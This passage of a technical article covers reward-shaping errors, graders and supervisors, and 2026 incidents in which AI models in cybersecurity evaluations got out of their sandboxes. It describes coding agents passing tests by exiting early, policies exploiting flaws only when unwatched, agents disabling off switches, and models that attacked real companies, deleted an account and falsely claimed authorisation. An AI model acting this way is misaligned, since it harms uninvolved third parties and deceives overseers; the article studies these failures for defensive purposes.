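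r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

When the code bootstraps from the next state s′, the potential Φ(s′) cancels out of the target. If the code set Φ(s′) to zero in the shaping reward but still bootstrapped, the target would be wrong by γΦ(s′). The simplest safeguard is to have one flag control both terms, so that the code drops the potential exactly when it drops the next state's value.

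### Clipped and missing values

Training programs sometimes clip rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep updates stable. Clipping after shaping stops the potentials from cancelling. Suppose the robot in the crash example, with every potential now correct, climbs from potential 0 to 8 in eight steps that each earn 1. On the last step, a delivery then earns 5 − 8 = −3 and a crash earns −2 − 8 = −10. Clipping turns both into −1, so both episodes total 7 and training no longer favors the delivery. In the curves, successes and failures settle at the same shaped return, and a large share of final-step rewards equal the clipping limit.

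Missing values cause trouble when the code computes a state's potential twice, on arrival and on departure, from different readings. Suppose the position sensor drops out on arrival and the code fills in a distance of 0, which gives the top score of 10. If the sensor is back by the next step, the code subtracts the real score, say 4, and the robot has gained 6 from the dropout. It can gain another 6 from the next dropout. If a fall also breaks the sensor, the false reading may be the last of the episode, and the code will reward the crash unless it handles terminal states correctly. In the logs, the problem shows up as isolated spikes in reward and a number of missing readings that grows during training. The code should save the potential it computes on arrival and reuse it on departure.

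### Learned potentials

A neural network can also compute the potential. If it has learned that positions near the goal are good, it will probably assign a high potential to a crash near the goal, and nothing in its training makes its output zero when an episode ends. Bahrpeyma therefore stresses that the programmer has to explicitly set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train such a network on the judgements of a vision-language model, which picks the image closer to the goal from each pair it is shown. Their definition sets the potential to zero in terminal states. In other states, it keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, so that the last step into the goal, which has a true reward of 1, always has a positive shaped reward. But the pseudocode for their training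 loop omits both the terminal case and the bound, and assigns the network's raw output to each new state. A programmer who worked only from the loop would reproduce the crash error.

The potential also changes during training. The guarantee holds if each step evaluates s with the potential at the time the agent leaves it and s′ with the potential at the time the agent arrives, because the terms still cancel in sequence. Problems can arise when the algorithm stores old steps and reuses them. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both terms of a stored step with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward at that moment, but updating only the arrival term breaks the cancellation.

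For example, suppose every state on a circular route had potential 1 when the robot drove it and has potential 3 after an update. With γ = 0.99, recomputing both terms gives an extra reward of −0.03 per step, or a discounted total of −3 for circling forever. Updating only the arrival term gives 1.97 per step, or a discounted total of 197. The logged returns of new episodes may look normal at first, because the mistake is in the stored rewards. It shows up earlier as a value estimate that climbs far above the returns the policy earns. Müller and Kudenko's system avoids this mistake by recomputing the stored shaping rewards after each update. The reward then changes slightly each time, and Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem does not cover how well the learner adapts to those changes.

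### Bonuses that a policy can collect repeatedly

The last row of the lava table comes from a bonus of max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which rewards progress but doesn't penalize moving back. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns a bonus of about 0.118. Repeating it forever with γ = 0.99 gives a discounted return of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either of the two tasks that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode.

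This agent was the safest in the table by crash rate alone. It rarely touched the lava because it stayed away from the opening and collected its bonus. A low crash rate therefore means little unless the success rate is also rising. The other sign was the extra reward, which totaled 11.0 to 11.5 in episodes that ran out of time, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the potential-based version.

Those totals leave out discounting, as many training logs do, and this can make correct shaping look suspicious. With a negative potential, a robot that stands still earns (γ − 1)Φ(s) per step, which is slightly positive. On an easier task without lava, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential circled until time ran out and never learned. Their timed-out episodes had higher undiscounted totals than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that standing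 still earned a slightly negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause remains unknown, so a loop is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove that the code contains a mistake.

A constant reward for every step is another repeatable bonus. Müller and Kudenko showed in their 2025 paper that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1) that the code never sets to zero at the end of an episode. Adding the constant can therefore change the best policy. Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from the robot's reward at each step to make it hurry, with γ = 1. A delivery after ten steps returns 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot does better by falling after two steps, which returns −2 − 2 = −4. The curves would show episodes getting shorter while deliveries decline.

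Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states depend on the agent's history, so the original proof doesn't cover them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that subtract such bonuses by the end of the episode, and proves that this leaves the best policies unchanged if a bonus never depends on later actions. It also notes that a 2015 paper on a general conversion method made a similar claim, which other researchers disproved in 2022. That method preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. A comment in the code that calls a bonus "potential-based" is therefore worth checking with the test on artificial episodes.

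### Reward code written by language models

Some developers now ask a language model to write the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 for a range of small tasks, mostly on grids, and trained a policy on each function. Two kinds of mistake recurred:

- Some functions paid a bonus at every step, which drowned out the reward for finishing. In a task with a key and a locked door, one function paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished about 5% of its episodes.
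- Others misread the interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action or relying on a data field that the documentation didn't mention.

Each function had to run on dummy inputs without an error before training began. That check cannot catch a repeatable bonus or a missing terminal case, because code with either flaw still runs. The interface mistakes were easier to prevent, and every function passed an automatic check for them when the prompt described the interface completely.

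Wang and colleagues also monitored the training curves with an automatic alarm, which warned of possible reward hacking when the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This would catch the circling agent, but it also seems to have raised false alarms. Removing the alarm increased success on one navigation task from 71% to 100% in an experiment with only three runs, apparently because the warnings had prompted rewrites of functions that were already helping. A slow learner with a useful bonus can look the same as a policy that exploits a bad one, so when the alarm goes off, people should read the code before rewriting it.

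Their results give some support to using a fixed list of known faults. On the same navigation task, success was 11.5% when the model revised its function using only the training figures. Adding a list of common faults raised this to 70.7%, and adding specific warnings raised it to 86.7%, though the difference between those two figures could be chance. The benefit may come mostly from having the list at all. When the model also had the list for its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from revision. Shaping can also reduce success. On a task with lava, functions written in one attempt lowered it from 64.4% with the original reward to 38.2%.

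### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids hand-written rewards by inferring a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best available. But states that no policy can reach don't affect expected return, so the inferred reward in those states is arbitrary. If the fence held in every recording, rewards of −100, 0 and +100 for driving off the ledge all fit equally well. The inferred value depends on the search's starting values and on how the reward model generalizes from other states.

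The recordings provide only slightly more information about states that the demonstrator could have entered but avoided. Suppose a delivery returns 5, and the person driving the robot always delivers even though the fence has a gap. If the driver is choosing the best option, going through the gap returns at most 5, so its return could be −100 or 4. In a larger building, where longer routes reduce the return of a delivery to 3, a policy trained with a return of 4 for the gap would drive through it.

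An inferred reward can contain the crash error even if nobody wrote it. Adding a potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, so nobody can tell from demonstrations whether the inferred reward includes one. It might include a potential that is 0 at the goal, where every recording ended, and 9 at the hole. The reward would fit the recordings perfectly, but once an episode could end in the hole, a crash would be worth 7 and a delivery 5. A developer who reuses an inferred reward should treat its values in excluded states as missing and set them by hand.

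### A grader that expected every test to finish

Developers who train language-model agents to write software often compute the reward by running tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which each task consists of an old version of a software project, a description of a problem, and hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass once the problem is fixed. The grader runs the tests on the agent's version and turns the result into a reward. The paper lists known ways to earn this reward without fixing the problem, including exiting early with a success status.

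*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains why an agent's code can pass tests by exiting early. When a program ends, it returns a number to the operating system, and zero conventionally means success. If the agent's code immediately ends the test process with a zero, no answers are checked, but a grader that reads only this number records a pass.

A grader whose default branch gives full reward when a process ends successfully assumes that the process has run all its tests. An agent can exploit this by ending the process successfully before the tests run. A safer grader gives reward only if every expected test has reported a result to a program that the agent cannot control, and it treats any other ending as a failure. In the training curves, the exploit would appear as a sudden rise in the pass rate while running times and the number of completed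 tests fall.

Counting completed tests would not catch every such trick. The same paper describes code that makes every comparison with the expected answer succeed, so all the tests run to the end and pass. A grader can check for this by including a comparison that should fail and rejecting any submission for which it succeeds.

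## Listing the excluded states and what keeps the policy out of them

Some assumptions are visible in the reward code. For example, a grader may be written on the assumption that every test finishes. Others are recorded outside the reward code, such as in a maintenance contract for a fence, a firewall rule, a list of blocked actions or a sentence in a prompt. An *assumption register* collects them in one document, with an entry for each excluded state.

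### Writing the register

To find entries, a developer can check which factors in the product that gives an episode's probability the design needs to be zero: those for certain starting states, environment transitions, or actions by the policy and other agents. Omissions are often easier to spot than assumptions. A missing sensor, a hazard with no case in the reward code, or an error message reading "this should never happen" usually means that someone ruled a state out. Comparing the training and deployment setups line by line also helps, because anything present only in training, such as a supervisor or a time limit, may have kept the policy out of an excluded state.

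The table shows two invented entries, one for the warehouse robot and one for a language-model agent that writes software.

| | Warehouse robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded state | Robot at the open edge of the floor | Agent connected to the live customer database |
| Barrier | Steel fence along the ledge | Configuration file with the address and password of a test copy |
| Evidence | Load test at installation, monthly inspection | One query in March, which returned only made-up customers |
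| Who maintains it | Site maintenance manager | Nobody named; the platform team last edited the file |
| What would break it | Rust, a forklift collision, removal for repairs | An edit to the file, or a password that also works on the live database |
| How anyone would notice | Tilt switch on each post | No alarm; a customer might complain |
| What the policy would do inside | Drove forward in 18 of 20 simulated trials without the fence | Unknown; in tests it often deletes and rebuilds tables |

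The evidence should concern the barrier itself. A year without falls is weak evidence that a fence works if the robot's route never went near it. Evidence also goes out of date, since a query run in March cannot rule out an edit made in April. One event may break both a barrier and its alarm, as when a forklift flattens a fence post and cuts the cable to its tilt switch. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

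The last row is for the conditional failure rate, which concerns what the policy does after the barrier has failed. "Not applicable, because this cannot happen" is therefore not a valid entry, but "Unknown" is acceptable until someone runs a test.

### Which barriers can change without retraining

Physical limits, such as the fence, can fail or be missing while the policy stays the same. A limit on running time can also keep a policy out of certain states, because it ends episodes before the policy reaches them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) reports that a learned policy for balancing a pole on a cart was perfectly safe in its original task, but its probability of staying safe fell to nearly zero when the experimenters lengthened the episodes.

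Of the things that keep a policy out of an excluded state, only the policy's own behavior can change through retraining alone, so developers should review the entries that rely on that behavior for every new version. Keeping the weights fixed gives only partial protection, because new inputs can still lead the same policy into states it has not reached before.

Other agents can change their behaviour at any time, and some have a reason to. The player in the copied-policy example benefited by steering the policy into unfamiliar states, and strong Go programs have lost to opponents who played in very unusual ways.

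Software isolation depends on permissions, network rules and passwords, which an administrator can change in seconds. The configuration file may also be wrong from the start. The best evidence of whether the isolation works comes from trying to cross it from inside the agent's environment, and repeating the attempt after every change.

Telling an agent that it is working on a test copy changes the policy's input but not the database connection, so the prompt cannot block access to live data. An instruction such as "do not touch live data" can lower the entry rate if the policy tends to follow such instructions. A false description can raise the conditional failure rate, because an agent told that it is working on a test copy may delete a table, which would be reasonable there but disastrous in a live database. Some 2026 evaluations also gave a false description, stating that the agent had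 no internet access. The register should therefore list the connection settings as the barrier and the prompt as dependent on them.

Action masks and overrides can also disappear without the policy being retrained. A *mask* removes certain actions before the policy chooses, while an *override* replaces an action after the policy chooses it. Both deserve closer attention because a policy trained with one may never learn to be safe without it.

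### What a mask leaves untrained

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of a policy with four actions, each with a score of 1 and so a probability of 25%. If the policy picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, an ordinary update changes the scores by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask blocks the third action, the other three have a probability of 33% each, and the same choice and reward change the scores by +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the blocked action's score stays the same.

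With a step size of 1, the scores are now 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If someone now removes the mask, the blocked action becomes the second most likely, at about 23%, although there is no evidence that it is good. In a neural network, updates to other actions and states would also shift the blocked action's score.

Huang and Ontañón tested the effect in a simple strategy game in which the policy directs workers to harvest resources. Trained policies earned the full return of 40 on every map with the mask, but without it their average return fell to 33.5 on a 4 × 4 map and 17.4 on a 24 × 24 map. On the larger map, about 150 actions per game, out of at most 200, selected an invalid unit. The game discards such actions, so the policies still earned some return. A robot whose mask had blocked "drive off the ledge" could not continue after taking that action without the mask.

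*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with a mask does not push a network to learn which features of a state make an action valid. The researchers added a training task in which the network predicts the valid actions, then used those predictions as the mask in deployment. The policy scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true mask, while the performance of ordinary masked policies collapsed without the true mask.

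Training without a mask has a cost of its own. If an action is useless in every state the policy visits, training keeps lowering its probability, and shared weights carry the decrease into unvisited states where the action is essential. Under certain conditions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that

π(a | s*) ≤ e⁻ᴷ / n

Here s* is an unvisited state where action a is valid, n is the number of actions, and K is the total suppression so far, which grows with each update. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability is at most 0.07%. The paper's example is a "descend" action that an agent needs only on a staircase. Training could suppress a robot's emergency reverse in the same way, since reversing only delays deliveries while the fence holds.

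### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a formal model of overrides. A *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor, plus one new function:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π

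This function equals π(a | s) when there is no override, and π(a | s) rescaled over the allowed actions when there is a mask. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the policy would act in other states before letting it continue.

A policy might get around an override by moving to states where the override is weaker, for example by disabling an off switch. It might also change its own choices so that they don't trigger the override. Whether training favours either tactic depends on which next action a′ the algorithm uses in its update target, r + γQ(s′, a′):

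- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimated value. The override does not appear in the target, so the algorithm learns the policy that would be best if there were no override.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the policy itself, before any override, and reaches the same result.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the system executes. Its values therefore include the effect of later overrides, but it picks the current action as if no override applied to it.
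- *Evolution strategies* try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They take every effect of the override into account, so they can learn both tactics.

Langlois and Everitt prove the first two results for policies stored as tables, provided that the system executes every action in every state infinitely often. An override that never fails breaks this condition because the system never executes the blocked action, so the learner gets no data on its result. Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution to converge, and they construct a task that has none. In that task, one action looks best until the policy always chooses it, and the override then makes it bad.

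Their main experiment has a flaw in the reward that an agent can exploit. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and the real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other. Completing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Before each real task, a supervisor simulates the policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average returns in the table follow from these rules, ignoring discounting.

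| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Return with supervisor | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A policy that behaved well in both simulation and real tasks would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only in simulation, so the supervisor never intervenes. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low returns, because the repeated aborts reveal that the reward is faulty. But a policy that ignores an override can still depend on it for safety. If the supervisor leaves, the Q-learning policy exploits the flaw in every real task, and its measured return rises from −2.6 to 2.8.

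Two further tests show that no single response is always right. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, which then makes many of its actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

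A developer can sometimes get both right by choosing which action the training program records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. If it records the action the policy selected, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment's dynamics and adapts to it. Recording the selected action would help with the whisky, but it would also teach a policy to rely on a supervisor.

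### A supervisor who is present only in training

Suppose the robot is at an open stretch of the ledge, where turning leads to a delivery with a return of 5 and driving forward leads to a fall with a return of −100. During training, a supervisor replaces "forward" with a turn. The values Q-learning learns depend on what the program records and on whether the supervisor ever fails to intervene.

| Recorded action | Supervisor misses | Learned value of "forward" | Behaviour without the supervisor |
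|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Never | 5 | No preference for turning, so it may fall |
| Executed | Never | Never updated | Depends on an unchecked guess |
| Executed | Sometimes | −100 | Turns |

In the first row's log, "forward" led to a delivery every time. If the supervisor's turn is also a little quicker than the robot's own, "forward" gets the higher value, and the robot learns to drive toward the edge and wait for the correction. Without the supervisor, the rate of harm then rises because the robot both goes to the edge often and fails when it gets there. Only the third row produces a robot that is safe without the supervisor, and it requires some falls, which should happen in a simulator.

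Experiments confirm that removing protection can lead to safety violations, but results differ on whether training with protection is worse than training without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used a *shield*, a program that blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state according to a model of the task. On average across six grid tasks, agents that never had a shield committed 3,153 safety violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. Agents that lost their shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes committed 1,867 and 502. When the shield was phased out gradually, the counts were 27 and 5, although the shield still provided some of the protection during training.

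By contrast, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that when agents played a snake game without a shield, the one trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one. Even a penalty of 100 for each blocked action did not close the gap. One likely reason the results differ is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed, while the snake agents could not. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as a benefit that a shielded agent need not learn to avoid danger by trial and error, but the agent then lacks that experience if the shield is removed.

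Some developers intend the protection to be permanent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same safety filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to choose actions that need few corrections. This design is reasonable, but the register then needs a separate entry for the filter, including its version and what happens if it crashes. The filter's accuracy also matters because a faulty shield can block the best safe action, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out.

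### When an action the policy needs disappears

A policy can also depend on certain actions being available. If a brake fails or a software service shuts down, the policy enters a state without an action it has always had. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied how much such losses can harm agents trained by *self-play*, in which one agent learns a game by playing both sides.

The attacker was a learning program that watched one player, the victim, and could remove a legal action at each decision, always leaving at least one. It alternated between 500 games in which the victim trained under the current removals and one update meant to make the victim lose more. Most tests used Leduc, a small poker game with three actions, and versions of it with more cards. The table gives the average winnings per hand for victims that used a neural network to estimate action values.

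| Decision situations for the victim | All actions | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

The victim lost 2.2 times as much under learned removal as under random removal in the smallest game, and 4.8 times as much in the largest. The two attacks may have affected different numbers of situations. When Kujur matched that number in the smallest game, using a simpler table-based agent, the loss was 2.32 under learned removal and 1.03 under random removal, so the choice of situations clearly mattered.

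The result closest to a barrier that changes after training comes from the same simpler agent. It won 0.05 per hand with all its actions and lost 0.58 when the removals began only at evaluation. After further training under the removals, it lost 2.65, and an agent trained from scratch under them lost 2.71. Much of the damage therefore comes from worse options and an opponent that can adapt to them, rather than from habits that retraining could fix.

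Removing actions at random during training reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but the margins of error overlap. Training with a set of random masks did not help. In a chase game on a grid, permanently removing "up" did no harm because the victim found another way round, but learned removal lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58. This suggests that a register should record where each action is essential as well as which actions exist, since losing the brake matters far more beside the ledge than in an open aisle.

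The evidence is limited to one author's experiments on small games with at most five actions. The attacker was also unusually powerful because it normally saw the victim's private cards, though it still caused a loss of 1.71 without seeing them. Ordinary breakdowns don't target the victim's weakest points, so the random column may be a better guide to their effects.

### Deleting states on the strength of causal knowledge

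Developers sometimes build an assumption into the learning problem by deleting the states they believe are impossible or pointless. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Aria and colleagues, 2024) automates this for tasks whose reward depends on a sequence of events. In its example, a robot must bring either coffee or soda to an office. The reward for soda is 1. The reward for coffee is 1 with probability 90% and 0.1 otherwise, because the machine sometimes malfunctions, for an average of 0.91. Soda has the higher reward, but a one-way door leads from the soda to a passage blocked by a flower pot, and a robot that hits the pot is stuck.

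The developer supplies this as a rule: after reaching the soda, the robot cannot reach the office before it hits the pot. The method combines the rule with a *reward machine*, a small diagram that tracks progress through the task and assigns rewards. It then calculates the best and worst future reward at each stage, leaving out any sequence of events that the rule forbids. Once the robot has reached the soda, both are 0, so its later choices cannot change its future reward. The method therefore makes that stage terminal, which ends the training episode before the robot explores the passage.

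Corazza and colleagues prove that learning still converges to the best policy if the rule is true, because the forbidden sequences then have probability zero and cannot affect expected return. Ending an episode early is also harmless if every continuation would have earned 0. In their case studies, the deletions made learning faster.

Now suppose a cleaner moves the flower pot and opens a way to the office. The soda is worth 1 again, but every training episode that reaches it still ends with 0, so the robot keeps fetching coffee and loses 0.09 per trip. More training cannot correct this, because the robot never continues past the soda during training.

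A false rule about a hazard is more dangerous. Suppose the passage also has a hatch that opens onto a drop with a reward of −100, and the rule is that the hatch is always shut. The worst-case calculation would normally include the drop, but the rule removes it from that calculation too. The stage is then worth 0 in training, though it may be worth −100 in reality. As a result, the robot has too little incentive to avoid the passage, which can raise the entry rate, and it gets no training on what to do beside an open hatch.

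Corazza and colleagues tested whether their method tolerates poor input by adding a redundant rule that made the reward machine five times larger. Learning was as fast as before. Their theorem excludes false rules, and they did not test any. Each deletion therefore needs a register entry that gives the rule, the evidence for it and the person who would know if it stopped being true. The developer should also keep the original task, because the shortened one lacks the states needed to test how the policy behaves after the rule fails.

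## A worked case from 2026: evaluations that assumed no internet access

The coding agent in the register was invented, but an assumption much like the one in its entry failed in 2026. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude language models could carry out cyberattacks. In a *capture-the-flag* test, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and in seven runs the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

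Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents covering six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a single run from January, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. It published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September.

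Harm occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate doesn't show how the models behave once they can reach the internet, and neither report gives the number of runs in which a model got online. If a model got online in 60 runs, the failure rate among those runs was 10%, and if it was 60,000 runs, the rate was 0.01%.

### Why the task was harmless only in isolation

The prompts named a target but did not limit where a model could look for the flag, so in practice it could attack whatever it could reach. That is acceptable in a sealed exercise, because every machine and company in reach is fictional. If even one route leads outside, the same behaviour becomes an attack on real systems whose owners have no part in the exercise.

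Test scores could not have revealed the problem, just as they could not for the two robot policies behind an intact fence. In a sealed exercise, a model that never checks who owns a machine captures the same flags as one that does.

Anthropic also ran the models without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

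The model's own judgement was the only safeguard left, and the false statement in the prompt weakened it, as a false claim about a test copy would. Designers of these exercises also often include realistic details, and in one test the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

### What each model did as the evidence mounted

In three of the four incidents, the model started looking elsewhere after losing its assigned target or failing to find the flag there. The table lists the incidents by model.

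| Model | Runs | Why it looked outside | How it described the real systems | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not find the flag on its target | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
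| Mythos 5 | 1 | Its plan relied on a public software registry | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Simulated, then real | It stopped by itself |

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package that the fictional company's staff would install. It spent most of the run trying to open an account on the registry, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it, less than an hour after publication. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database, and described the installations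 as a scripted part of the exercise.

Anthropic later paused this transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model had settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online at around action 1,400, even as the evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

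Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could connect from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account. It claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers to follow-up questions. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

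The internal research model was more careful at first. It ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, for example, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, attacked neighbouring machines and gained access to one. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

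The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its broken task, but an error in the test software stopped it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It never called its environment a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. In 1%, it considered that they might belong to someone else.

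### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). By its account, the models attacked real systems because they falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, which Anthropic said was arguably a reasonable belief given the prompt. Anthropic saw some cause for optimism because only the newest model stopped, but it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

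In September, Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models had believed, because its only evidence was the models' own statements. It now found two faults in the models themselves. One was *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

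The two explanations are partly compatible. An open connection explains how the models entered the excluded state, and biased reasoning and recklessness would explain what they did there. The explanations conflict over whether a false belief caused the attacks.

A separate case suggests that the configuration error was not the whole problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own capture-the-flag test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

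### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*. It cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times. The table gives the main results.

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
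| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns |
| | Signs that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
| | Plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Internal model, where it had originally stopped | None | Stopped within 10 actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| | Company made to look fictional | Stopped in 0% |
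| | Statement that the situation was real, inserted into its reasoning | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7, during the attack | None | Acted against the company in about 69% of reruns |
| | Record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| | Banner forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When there were signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting at the same rate. It abandoned the original route only when given an unambiguous statement.

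Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The internal model's beliefs about reality did affect its behaviour, but its decision to stop looks like luck. It had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions. If those chances were independent, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If they were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the one good outcome in the July report is poor evidence that newer models behave better.

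Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. The important question was whether the model had permission, which came up in only 1.5% of unprompted reruns.

Anthropic also found that a model's own recent actions could outweigh an instruction. It reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one more turn came between the reminder and the harmful step, and in 40% when three turns did.

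Another change to the instructions let the internal model end a broken task without penalty, and it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that being unable to quit contributed to the harm. The Opus 4.6 run, in which the model tried and failed to quit eight times, fits the same pattern.

These rates are less precise than they look, because most reruns began with a transcript that already contained many steps towards an attack, and language models graded the results. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated, the resulting text contained some sign of "this is real". The tools' output can be false, so Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model's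 statements did not match its internal state.

### The 82% figure

Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation to see how models would act from the start of a task. In one, an automated auditor gave models a capture-the-flag task that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. The 82% figure comes from this simulation, although some secondary reports attribute it to resampled runs of the real incident.

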